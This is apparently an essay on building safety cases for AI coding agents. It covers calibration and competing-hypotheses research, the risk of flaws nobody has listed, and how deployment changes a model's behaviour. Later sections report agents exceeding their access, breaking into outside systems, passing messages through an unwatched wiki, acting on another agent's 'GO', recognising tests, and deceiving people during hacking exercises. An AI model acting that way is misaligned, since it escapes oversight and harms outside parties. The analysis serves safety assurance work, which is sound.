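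The first experiment suggests that listing doubts may not help people tell which claims are weak. People were more confident in their chosen answer when they had written stronger reasons for it (a correlation of 0.56), but their confidence did not correlate with the strength of the reasons against it (0.00). Koriat and colleagues suggest that writing contrary reasons made people less confident in general, but that they still relied on supporting reasons to decide which answers to trust most. An engineer who did the same might lower her confidence in all ten claims by five points, including the seven that are true.

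Later research is mixed. *Known Unknowns* (2015) lists considering the alternative and appointing a devil's advocate among the techniques that tend to improve calibration. Research on expert witnesses has had less success. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe experiments by Sauerland and colleagues in which people acting as experts favoured the side that had hired them. Telling them to consider evidence for and against a witness's reliability didn't reduce the bias, and neither did giving them three alternative scenarios. Arbiyah and colleagues presented an alternative scenario before people read the case file, and found a very small effect that appeared only when they combined two experiments.

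### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Two related exercises have worked with individuals. Koriat and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one had expected it. The bias shrank greatly when people briefly explained in writing how the opposite result could have come about. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that Lord, Lepper and Preston found in 1984 that people were less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence if they first imagined how they would have reacted had it pointed the other way.

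Both exercises are like a premortem because people have to explain an outcome they don't believe in, but neither involved a team forecasting the success of its own plan. A fall in confidence after a premortem wouldn't show that the exercise had worked, because a team that was already well calibrated would become underconfident. To find out whether premortems improve calibration, researchers have to follow the plans until they succeed or fail.

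### Eliminating hypotheses in intelligence work

Richards Heuer developed the analysis of competing hypotheses at the CIA. An analyst using this method draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each explanation. The analyst counts only the evidence against each explanation and picks the one with the least against it.

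Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, show what can go wrong with this count. Suppose five pieces of evidence have these ratings, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent):

- Explanation A: 2, 2, 2, 2, −2
- Explanation B: 0, 0, 1, 0, −1

B wins because it has −1 against it and A has −2, even though four pieces of evidence strongly favour A. Some defenders of elimination in safety engineering also say that favourable evidence counts only if it removes a doubt. Their rule is less drastic, because engineers can use a favourable result to answer a doubt, whereas Heuer's final count leaves out favourable results.

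Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, had training in the method and used it, and the other half worked however they liked. The task was to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language. The researchers could therefore calculate the right probabilities with Bayes' rule, treating the characteristics as independent:

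| Tribe | Share of population | Probability for this man |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

The analysts who used the method were off by an average of 26 percentage points for each tribe, compared with 21 points for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of a benefit. Analysts who used the method were much better at rating how useful each piece of evidence was (a correlation of 0.68 with the correct ratings, against 0.17 for the others), but this did not make their final probabilities more accurate.

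Dhami, Belton and Mandel read the same analysts' written work to see what they had done. Of the 25 who used the method, only 5 followed the instruction to count just the evidence against each tribe. Three of the 25 took account of how common the tribes were, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't use the method. Conda was the most likely tribe, and 36% of those who used the method chose it, compared with 33% of those who didn't.

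If all four tribes were equally common, the same evidence would make Acanda the most likely, at 36%, with Conda at 33%. An analyst who weighed all 12 characteristics perfectly but forgot the population figures would therefore choose Acanda, the rarest tribe. A list of doubts about the company's coding agent leaves out the same kind of information, because each doubt is about this agent and none is about how often similar agents with similar permissions have damaged something in their first six months.

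Most analysts skipped steps, so the trial tested the method as people use it rather than as Heuer designed it, which is the more useful test for an organisation deciding whether to train its staff. The task also gave the analysts all four explanations in advance, so it could not test whether the method helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, which may be the main benefit of listing doubts about an AI agent.

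Other trials have been no more encouraging. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. People who used the method gave probabilities that were no more consistent with each other or with the evidence. Karvetski and Mandel also describe their earlier experiment with Irwin, in which users treated two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious increased this error. Engineers could make the same mistake with three clean test results that all depend on one checking script.

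In several trials, participants showed little bias for the method to remove. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, taught 191 law students either the method or general facts about bias, and both groups mostly chose questions that could have cleared the suspect. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that most of the 62 Dutch military analysts they tested did not show confirmation bias. In a separate experiment with 161 university staff and students, Heuer's table did not reduce the bias, but a version with the rows and columns swapped did.

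Otzipka and Volbert ran the test closest to a safety case, because it examined whether experts favour the side that hires them. The 159 participants, psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess testimony, read a file on alleged child abuse as if they were experts hired by the defence, the victim's side or the court. Those hired by the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those hired by the victim's side did, and using a more structured method of eliminating alternative explanations made no significant difference. But the comparison group also used elimination, because it followed German practice, which requires experts to consider and reject alternative explanations. The trial therefore doesn't show that elimination itself is useless.

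The most worrying result for calibration comes from a 2025 experiment by Otzipka with 222 law students. According to Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), a review of the trials, students who used the method became more confident in their view of a suspect's guilt but no more accurate. A careful procedure can make people feel that their confidence is justified. Some weak evidence points the other way. Dhami, Belton and Mandel report that a 2008 study by Lehner and colleagues, with only 24 participants, found less confirmation bias among inexperienced users of the method, but not among experienced analysts.

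### What did improve accuracy

Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts more than the method did. Their probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the group that used the method and 154% in the other group. Mandel and colleagues corrected this by finding the nearest set of probabilities that did add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and averaging the answers of just two or three analysts gave most of that further improvement.

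These figures somewhat overstate the analysts' skill. Anyone who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by only 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst even after the correction. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random answers reduced the error about as much, because averages move towards 25%. But larger groups of analysts also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random answers could not achieve.

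The company could copy this with little effort by asking three engineers to separately estimate the chance of a destructive change before they discuss it, then averaging their answers. This would remove some of their individual errors, but not an error that all three share.

Training and feedback can also help. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues report that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments. Koriat and colleagues describe a study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which 12 people answered 200 quiz questions in each of 11 sessions and saw their calibration after each session. Their overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0, with nearly all the improvement after the first round of feedback. The improvement did not carry over to questions with different content, so engineers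 who become well calibrated about unit tests may still be badly calibrated about database migrations.

Some people need to be more confident. Mandel and colleagues cite research in which intelligence analysts' real forecasts were underconfident and became more accurate when researchers moved them closer to 0% or 100%. Asking those analysts for more reasons to doubt themselves would probably have made their calibration worse. A company can't tell whether its reviewers should be more or less confident until it has scored some of their predictions.

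### What people miss when a list is incomplete

A person reading a list of doubts also has to judge how much the list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people do this, using a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven main branches included the ignition system, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced garage mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch.

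Other mechanics saw a diagram with three of the branches missing. They should have counted all the cases from those branches under "all other problems". For example, if the missing branches would have accounted for 35 cars and "all other problems" for 5, these mechanics should have put 40 cars there. But the number in that category rose only about half as much as it should have. Students made the same kind of mistake.

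The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes that aren't in front of them (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under one of the branches they can see (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). Each could affect a manager who reads the company's record for its 3,000 tests and sees four open doubts. The manager may think of no others, treat a new worry as a version of one of the four, or assume that the security engineer would have listed anything serious.

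Adding a line for "other doubts" is therefore not enough, since the diagram already had one and the mechanics still put too little in it. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch in two made it seem more important. Similarly, when the British analysts judged only whether the man's tribe was hostile or friendly, their two probabilities added up to about 100%, but when those groups were split into four tribes, the total was far above 100%. If the company splits "faulty database update" into five kinds, a reader may overestimate that danger while still underestimating dangers that nobody has listed.

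### From quizzes to rare failures

None of these experiments used a safety case or AI test results, and there are reasons to expect different results from experts judging an AI agent. One is that quizzes may exaggerate overconfidence. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration and the coherence of subjective probability judgments* describes the argument that researchers pick too many trick questions. Overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when they choose questions at random from a natural set. If experts start out less overconfident than the students in Oregon, there is less for them to correct by listing doubts.

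Dhami, Belton and Mandel argue that Heuer's method should do even worse on real intelligence problems, which are harder and have messier evidence than the one about the tribes. This is plausible for a method that only rearranges evidence, but safety engineers can also gather more, which the volunteers judging the Sabines could not. For example, an engineer who doubts a checking script can test it. The experiments tested whether listing doubts improves people's judgment, but for an AI agent, most of the benefit may come from investigating those doubts.

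People also struggle to estimate how often rare failures happen. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur. People overestimated rare causes, underestimated common ones, and exaggerated certain causes whatever their frequency, partly because some are easier to remember or imagine. They could not correct these errors even when told to avoid them. An engineer who has just read about an agent wiping a database may therefore give too much weight to that reason for doubt, and too little to a slow leak of passwords that the news did not cover.

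The usual scores are poor at detecting mistakes about rare events. If an agent fails 1 time in 100 and an engineer estimates 1 in 1,000, she is wrong by a factor of ten, which could decide whether the company should release the agent. But her expected Brier score is only about 0.8% worse than if she had given the right figure. Detecting such errors also takes a great many claims. Suppose a team gives 99% to each of 100 independent claims, but such claims come true only 97% of the time. On average, three claims would fail instead of the one the team expects, yet there is a 19% chance that at most one would fail. If each claim covers six months of use, even that weak check would take years for a company with only a few agents.

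A laboratory test on an AI agent could be much quicker. Researchers could build 40 small practice systems, plant a dangerous flaw in half of them, and give two groups of engineers the same test results. In equal time, one group would write the case for safety and the other would list doubts. Every engineer would then estimate the probability that each system was safe. A third group could list doubts and run tests to investigate them. Comparing the groups' Brier scores would separate the effect of listing doubts from the effect of investigating them. But because half the systems would be flawed, the test would be much better at showing whether engineers can tell safe systems from dangerous ones than whether they are right 99% of the time when they say 99%.

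## What can be done about defeaters nobody has thought of?

Engineers can investigate a doubt only after somebody has raised it. An argument by elimination needs a complete list of faults, but people are bad at noticing what a list leaves out, as the example of the mechanics with the shortened fault diagram shows. A team that has removed every doubt on its list still has to ask how likely it is that a serious flaw was missing from it.

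### What remains after the last listed doubt

Suppose the company with the coding agent sorts the possibilities into three groups before it investigates any of them. It gives a probability of 0.5 to the agent being safe, 0.4 to the agent having at least one flaw on the list, and 0.1 to the agent having only flaws that nobody has listed. Out of 100 such agents, 50 would be safe, 40 would have a listed flaw and 10 would have only unlisted ones. The engineers then check for every listed flaw and find none. This rules out the 40, and 50 of the remaining 60 are safe:

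$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5+0.1} \approx 0.83, \qquad P(\text{unlisted flaw}) = \frac{0.1}{0.5+0.1} \approx 0.17.$$

An agent with only unlisted flaws passes all these checks, just as a safe one does, so the odds of the agent being safe rather than having such flaws stay at 5 to 1. The company can truthfully report that it has removed all identified doubts, but it should be only 83% confident that the agent is safe.

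In practice, the engineers would find some of the listed flaws and fix them. The answer is still 83% if listed and unlisted flaws occur independently and the fixes add no new flaws. But if careless development causes both kinds, finding many listed flaws is a reason to expect more unlisted ones, and confidence should be lower.

With these starting figures, ruling out the listed flaws cannot raise confidence above 83%. To reach 99%, the company would have had to give unlisted flaws a starting probability of about 0.005 instead of 0.1. But if a further search finds flaws that account for half of the unlisted probability, and the engineers rule those out too, confidence rises to 0.5/0.55, or 91%.

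The 0.1 is a judgement, but the company can compare it with experience. It implies that one unsafe agent in five is unsafe only because of something nobody listed. If nobody had listed the cause of 10 of the company's last 20 serious software failures, a half would be a better estimate than a fifth. The starting figures would then be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and removing every listed doubt would leave confidence at 67%.

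### The hypothesis that something else is wrong

Philosophers call the possibility of an unspecified alternative the catch-all hypothesis. Bayes' rule is hard to apply to it because the rule requires an estimate of how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. An engineer can estimate how often an agent that misuses live passwords would pass a certain test, but not how often an agent with an unknown flaw would pass, because that depends on the flaw.

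Say that the company, now at 83%, runs another 1,000 tasks and sees no destructive change. A safe agent would always produce this result. If an agent with an unlisted flaw would produce it with probability $x$, then

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{0.83}{0.83 + 0.17x}.$$

This gives 98% if $x$ is 0.1, 91% if it is 0.5, and 83% if it is 1. The test logs are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which figure is right.

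Scientists face a similar problem when they accept a theory because it has beaten its known rivals. The encyclopedia entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought there were probably a thousand further hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment showing light isn't a stream of particles doesn't prove it is a wave, unless those are the only two possibilities.

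The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this worry into an argument from history, known as the problem of unconceived alternatives. Mechanics passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to modern physics. At each stage, the evidence that persuaded scientists to accept one theory also supported the later theories that replaced it. Scientists passed over those later theories because they hadn't thought of them. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably in the same position.

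Many philosophers are unconvinced. Philip Kitcher replies that someone should produce a serious rival before anyone gives up a good theory. Other critics point out that science as a whole may think of a rival that individual scientists miss. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff (2011) finds two answers to this criticism inadequate. In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén argues that the chance of an unseen rival depends on how scientific communities are organised and how long ago the theory first appeared.

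Kitcher's reply doesn't carry over well to safety. Physicists can keep using a theory until somebody finds a better one, and they usually lose little by waiting. A company that waits for somebody to find a missed flaw may learn about it only after an agent has deleted a database. Dellsén's point is more useful because the company can ask how many different people have looked for flaws and for how long. Three people spent less than three working days looking for doubts about the company's test results, whereas physicists tested Newton's theory for two centuries before Einstein replaced it.

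Encouragingly, many of the defeaters missing from a safety case are probably already known to someone other than the people who wrote it, whereas nobody in 1700 could have described general relativity. At BlackBerry QNX, for example, some programmers had long known that they sometimes skipped a required step, but the company learned of this only when it asked a better question.

### When a failed search counts as evidence

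Scientists sometimes trust a theory partly because they have looked hard for an alternative and found none. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014) that this can be reasonable. They were interested in theories that physicists can't yet test directly, such as string theory.

Let $T$ mean that the theory agrees with all past and future observations, $F$ that scientists have searched for an alternative without success, and $Y$ the number of alternatives that exist. The proof assumes that:

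- the failed search affects belief in $T$ only through what it indicates about $Y$
- $Y$ is independent of how hard the problem is
- a larger $Y$ never makes a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely
- a larger $Y$ never makes $T$ more likely
- for at least two possible values of $Y$, the larger one makes both a failed search and $T$ less likely.

It then follows that

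$$P(T \mid F) > P(T).$$

The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, provided that they aren't certain of it.

The same reasoning applies to unlisted flaws as to rival theories. Suppose a new team spends a week looking for flaws in the company's agent and finds none, and that it had a 50% chance of finding a flaw if one existed. Confidence rises from 83% to 91%, just as it would if the agent passed a test that half of flawed agents fail.

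But a search can also fail because the searchers aren't good enough, and Dawid and colleagues warn that a failed search may support this explanation more strongly than it supports the theory. Suppose the engineers think there is a 90% chance that a very new kind of agent has an unlisted flaw, and that the team is equally likely to be good at finding such flaws (it finds one 80% of the time) or poor at it (20%). If the team finds nothing, the chance that the agent is safe rises from 10% to 18%, while the chance that the team is poor at finding flaws rises from 50% to 75%.

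The company can test the team to tell these explanations apart. Somebody else could hide ten flaws in a copy of the system and count how many the team finds. This would measure the team's skill at finding flaws like those ten, all of which somebody had thought of.

Another objection, made in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, is that the proof begs the question, because it can persuade only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without direct evidence. This objection matters less in engineering, where a company can check how often its systems failed after a search had found nothing. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version that doesn't require the number of alternatives to be independent of the problem's complexity. This version is better for safety work, since a complicated agent may both contain more flaws and be harder to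 search.

Even if a failed search for alternatives provides some support, that support may be small. Tushar Menon argued that it is significant only if people choose implausible starting probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the probabilities required are plausible in a successful research field. The earlier paper suggests checking how often scientists had found the right theory in similar cases. A maker of aircraft software could point to decades of comparable cases, but the company has almost no record of hazard lists for coding agents later proving complete.

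### Can a finite review be good enough?

John Rushby thinks a safety case should be indefeasible, meaning that no new information would take away the reasons for believing it. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) introduces the idea with a story from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is not indefeasible, because learning that the clock had stopped would take away her reason for it.

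Rushby's strict version of the standard requires that no information exists that would make us withdraw our belief in the case. The version he calls more realistic requires that we can't imagine any. A finite review can't show that a case for an open-ended system meets the strict version. It can show that the case meets the realistic one, but reviewers could also reach that result because they are tired or lack imagination.

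Rushby expects this objection. He says engineers who claim their hazard list is complete should support that claim with evidence about the method they used, how diligently they applied it, and how well it has worked before. He accepts that nobody can be certain of having identified every assumption, but he prefers a case in which engineers state "this is where we make our stand" to one that leaves room for unspecified exceptions.

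This doesn't remove the 0.1 from the company's calculation, but it gives people evidence to use when they argue about that number.

The standard may be most useful for deciding when to stop looking for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, require that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision to deploy. They still expect some doubts to remain, such as what would happen if a system designed to tolerate two simultaneous faults had a third.

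Rushby thinks such a demanding standard will limit frivolous doubts rather than let reviewers raise them forever, because a nearly finished case already contains the answers to most of them. That seems right for a stable design such as an aircraft's braking system. He is more cautious about machine learning. His standard requires engineers to know and list the possibilities, but they may not understand a learned system's internal structure or everything it will encounter. He proposes gathering part of the evidence while such systems are running.

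### Counting what two reviews missed

Engineers can estimate how many defeaters two reviewers have missed by using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defeaters in the company's case, and another, working separately, finds 15. They have 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20, so she probably finds about half of all the defeaters that exist. If her 15 are half, there are 30 in total. In general,

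$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers each reviewer found and $m$ is the number they share. Together they found $20 + 15 - 10 = 25$ different defeaters, so about 5 remain unseen.

Suppose instead that both reviewers took the same training course, which taught them to look in the same places, and that 13 of the defeaters they find are the same. The estimate falls to 300/13, or about 23. They have found 22 between them, so only about one seems to be missing. The reviewers found three fewer defeaters than before, but the company is more confident that they found nearly everything.

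The estimate can also be far too low even when the reviewers work independently, because some defeaters are harder to notice than others. Suppose there are 20 easy defeaters, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 20 defeaters, and both reviewers find 16.4, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 24, with fewer than one unseen, but the true total is 40, with more than 16 unseen. Most of the unseen defeaters are hard ones, which the company is also least likely to find by other means.

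The estimate of 30 would be uncertain even if every assumption were true, because the numbers are small. Its standard error is about 3.4, so the number unseen could easily be anything from none to about eleven.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues compared several formulas with the actual number of defects in inspected documents. With too few inspectors, no formula was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. Briand's team recommended a formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. A 2001 simulation by Khaled El Emam and Oliver Laitenberger had more favourable results for teams of two. Using a suitable estimate to decide whether to inspect again led to better decisions than never inspecting again.

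Defeaters are harder to count than software defects because, as with the i|n score, the number depends on how people divide up their doubts. Reviewers also have to work separately before they compare notes. In the outside review of DeepMind's safety case, the reviewers' list of 20 defeaters included ten that DeepMind had already noted. If those ten were DeepMind's whole list, the formula would give $20 \times 10 / 10 = 20$ and imply that none were missing. But the reviewers had read DeepMind's list first, so a large overlap was almost guaranteed.

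The company should therefore be suspicious of a low estimate, but take a high one as a warning that many doubts remain to be found. If two reviewers each find 15 doubts and only three are the same, the formula gives an estimate of 75 doubts in total. The reviewers have found only 27 of them, so the company has little excuse to stop looking.

### Searching more widely

Systematic hazard analysis makes engineers ask questions they might otherwise skip. One method, STPA, starts with a diagram of who controls what. For each control action, engineers ask what happens if nobody takes it, if someone takes it when they shouldn't, or if it comes at the wrong time, lasts too long or stops too soon. For the action "stop the agent", they would ask whether an engineer could stop it within a minute, and what would happen if stopping it left a database update half finished.

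Twelve control actions would produce 48 questions, and a reviewer can check whether the team has answered them all. This makes the search complete for the diagram, but the diagram may leave something out. If the company forgets to include its release software, none of the 48 questions will be about it, and the team may miss a problem it would probably have considered otherwise, such as that software running a faulty update.

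*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA and two other methods to a coding agent at a typical frontier laboratory, a scenario reconstructed from public documents. The methods exposed different problems. Outsiders couldn't verify who was responsible for certain decisions, delays could make a correct intervention useless, and everyday variation in how people worked could gradually weaken the safeguards. Tests of the model alone could easily miss all three. This is good evidence that such methods raise relevant doubts about agents, and the differences in their findings suggest that a company shouldn't rely on one method to find everything. But there is no known list of the scenario's flaws, so nobody can tell what share of them the three methods together found.

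Reviewers with different backgrounds can help for the same reason. If each reviewer independently misses half of the flaws, four reviewers together miss only about 6%. But if the four share the same training, and 20% of the flaws are invisible to anyone with that training, they will together miss about 22%, even if each still misses half overall. A fifth reviewer with the same background would hardly change this. The company would do better to ask a database administrator, somebody from customer support who knows which records matter, or an engineer who has caused an outage.

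### Protection that doesn't depend on the list

Some measures work against a flaw even when nobody knows what it is. If the company keeps hourly backups where the agent can't reach them, it can recover most lost records whether the cause was a bad command, a stolen password or something nobody had imagined. Such safety margins depend on listing the harm, which is easier than listing its causes. They don't help with a harm that is missing from the list, and backups don't help if passwords leak.

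Backups also don't make the company's top claim more likely to be true, because a deletion counts as a destructive change even if somebody restores the files. If the engineers want credit for the backups, they need a separate claim that no customer will permanently lose more than an hour of data.

Limited deployment reduces the damage from unlisted flaws while giving people a chance to find them. If a flaw causes one destructive change in every 100 tasks, the first 100 real tasks have a 63% chance of revealing it and would cause about one destructive change on average. Running all 10,000 tasks without monitoring the agent would cause about 100. Rare flaws are harder to catch this way. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer points out that a problem can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in deployment. For example, a flaw that causes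 a destructive change in one task in 5,000 has a 55% chance of not appearing in 3,000 tests, but would cause about two destructive changes in 10,000 tasks.

The 3/n bound uses only the number of clean tasks. Rushby combines a clean record with confidence from the safety case. Let $c$ be the company's confidence that the agent has no flaw, and let $q$ be the chance that a flawed agent makes a destructive change in any one task. The chance of completing $n$ tasks without a destructive change is

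$$c + (1-c)(1-q)^n.$$

The second term shrinks as $n$ grows, but the first doesn't. At 83% confidence, the company therefore has at least an 83% chance of completing all 10,000 tasks cleanly, however bad a flaw might be.

Clean real tasks improve on this, because a serious flaw would probably have shown itself. Rushby uses a result by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo that makes the most pessimistic assumption about $q$. Applied to the company's 83%, it gives:

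| Clean real tasks so far | Tasks left | Chance of completing the rest cleanly, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 88% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 95% |

This is a good argument for combining the two approaches, since testing alone would require nearly 600,000 clean tests. But the calculation relies on the 83%, which already includes a guess about unlisted flaws, and it assumes that $q$ stays constant, although $q$ may change if the tasks or the model change.

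Rushby considers 90% confidence, together with enough failure-free experience, adequate for certifying even very critical systems. He cites civil aviation, where no aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the strictest certification level. He notes that this remains true after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because as far as anyone knew the software met its requirements and the requirements were wrong. That is a fair defence of the software standard, but it offers little reassurance about missing hazards, since even a complete check against the wrong requirements would have missed the danger.

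### Do AI agents make the list harder to complete?

An aircraft's software can send only certain signals to certain parts, but a coding agent can write new software, run it and use the result to do something else. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, calls an agent's freedom to choose how to carry out a task "delegated discretion". He argues that OpenAI's agents used this freedom to widen their access before breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that OpenAI was responsible for the conditions that made this possible. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe agents that used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions.

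Hardly anyone would have put that wiki on a hazard list, but an engineer could have raised the broader doubt that "the agents may communicate through a channel we aren't watching", which covers the wiki and many other routes. Because agents can act in open-ended ways, engineers can't hope to list every route to a harm, so they have to describe hazards more broadly. A broadly described hazard is harder to rule out, because showing that no unwatched channel exists takes more than checking a few known websites.

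New abilities in a model can also make an old list incomplete. If the supplier's next model is much better at finding passwords, the company may face a danger that wasn't worth listing in January, even if its own software hasn't changed. The company should then raise its estimate for unlisted flaws and search again.

Tests also become less informative if models adapt to them. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to see how they behave when they believe they are unobserved. He predicts that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about this behavior. If he is right, $x$ in the company's calculation would be close to 1, and further tests would leave confidence near 83%. Developers already know that models may recognize tests, but this recognition can hide other flaws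 that they don't know about.

His prediction may be too pessimistic, because it applies to flaws that an agent conceals when it suspects a test, and many flaws aren't concealed. An agent that misreads a database schema, for example, will also misread it under test. Engineers can also run thousands of copies of an agent on the same task and examine every command, which nobody can do with an aircraft. So the list is harder to complete for agents in some ways, but ordinary mistakes are easier to search for.

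### Does hazard analysis need a science of agents?

Some AI safety researchers think the problem is more fundamental than missing defeaters. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that it isn't clear how to apply the methods of safety engineering to advanced AI, or whether they would work. Long, who is himself a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, thinks that engineers who try these methods immediately run into the unsolved problems of agent foundations, which is theoretical research on what agents are and how they pursue goals.

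Long explains that a safety engineer first draws a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody is responsible for some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the designer is responsible for things outside their control. The engineer then specifies the environment in which the system must be safe. Both steps are fairly simple for a braking system. But a coding agent may write a program that keeps running after the task ends, and it isn't obvious whether that program is part of the system. The agent can also change the environment it was meant to be safe in, for instance by editing the rules that determine which commands need approval.

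Listing hazards raises the same kind of question. An engineer can list the ways a valve might fail because she knows how valves work. To list the ways an agent might pursue a task, she would need to know which goals it has learned, which plans it can find and how it would respond to a barrier. Without a theory of these things, she can still write a list, but she has little reason to think it is nearly complete.

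Safety engineers can argue that they don't need to predict everything an agent might try. They can rely on design decisions to reduce the chance of harm, as Feakins and colleagues recommend. Hazard analysis can start from the losses people want to prevent and the controls that prevent them, treating the agent as a component that might issue any command at any time. The three-method study of a coding agent found plausible problems this way without a theory of the agent's goals.

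This answer is strongest for claims about barriers that don't depend on the agent's choices. The company needs hardly any theory of agents to argue that the database will reject a delete command from the agent's account. It needs more to argue that the agent won't find another password, because that depends on how well the agent can search. To argue that the agent won't persuade a tired engineer to run the command herself, the company would have to know how persuasive the agent can be and when it would try, and it can't learn either with much confidence from a hazard list or any existing theory.

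## How do recorded limits hold up after an agent is deployed?

A test result describes the system tested, and a deployed agent soon differs from it. The model, tools and permissions may change, the agent's memory fills with notes from earlier sessions, and people outside the pilot team start asking it for different things.

Some of these changes happen without anyone deciding on them. The agent in the earlier case makes a destructive change in one of every 100 tasks where it has a live password. If the number of such tasks drifts from 500 to 1,500, the company should expect 15 destructive changes instead of 5, even though the agent is the same.

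The instructions and software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that adding ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during one hacking test by a factor of more than 100. Evidence about a model in one setting may therefore be badly misleading about the same model in another.

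An agent's setting also includes other agents. One OpenAI agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on another company's system, then carried on after a second agent sent it the word "GO". A company that tests agents one at a time and then deploys fifty that share files has little evidence about how the fifty will behave together.

### What a model update reopens

Suppose the supplier releases a new version on 1 April and nothing else changes. The company's record for its 3,000 tests names a new version as a reason to reopen the whole entry. This is safe but wasteful, because some of what the engineers learned doesn't depend on the model:

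| Finding or doubt | After the update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The checking script found all 80 planted changes | Stands | The engineers were testing the script |
| The database refuses to alter or delete records for the agent's account | Stands | It refuses whichever model asks |
| On tasks like the tests, the agent makes a destructive change less than about 1 time in 980 | Reopens | The tests used the old version |
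| The agent can't reach another database password | Reopens | The new version may find one that the engineer missed |
| Many test tasks may be near copies | Still open | The tasks are the same |
| The agent may recognise the tests | Still open, and perhaps worse | The new version may notice more |

Behaviour can change a lot between versions. Anthropic ran eight of its models through a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Opus 4.7 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 22% of runs. The rate was 39% for Opus 4.8, 31% for Opus 5, 82% for Mythos 5 and 33% for the next version, Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the software running the exercise actively pushed the models towards bad behaviour. But they rose and fell between versions,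 so a company can't assume that a newer version is at least as safe as the one it tested.

A deployer can't rely on the supplier to notice a difference between versions of a model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries. Its tests at the time showed only a small decline, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably made the model unusually misaligned.

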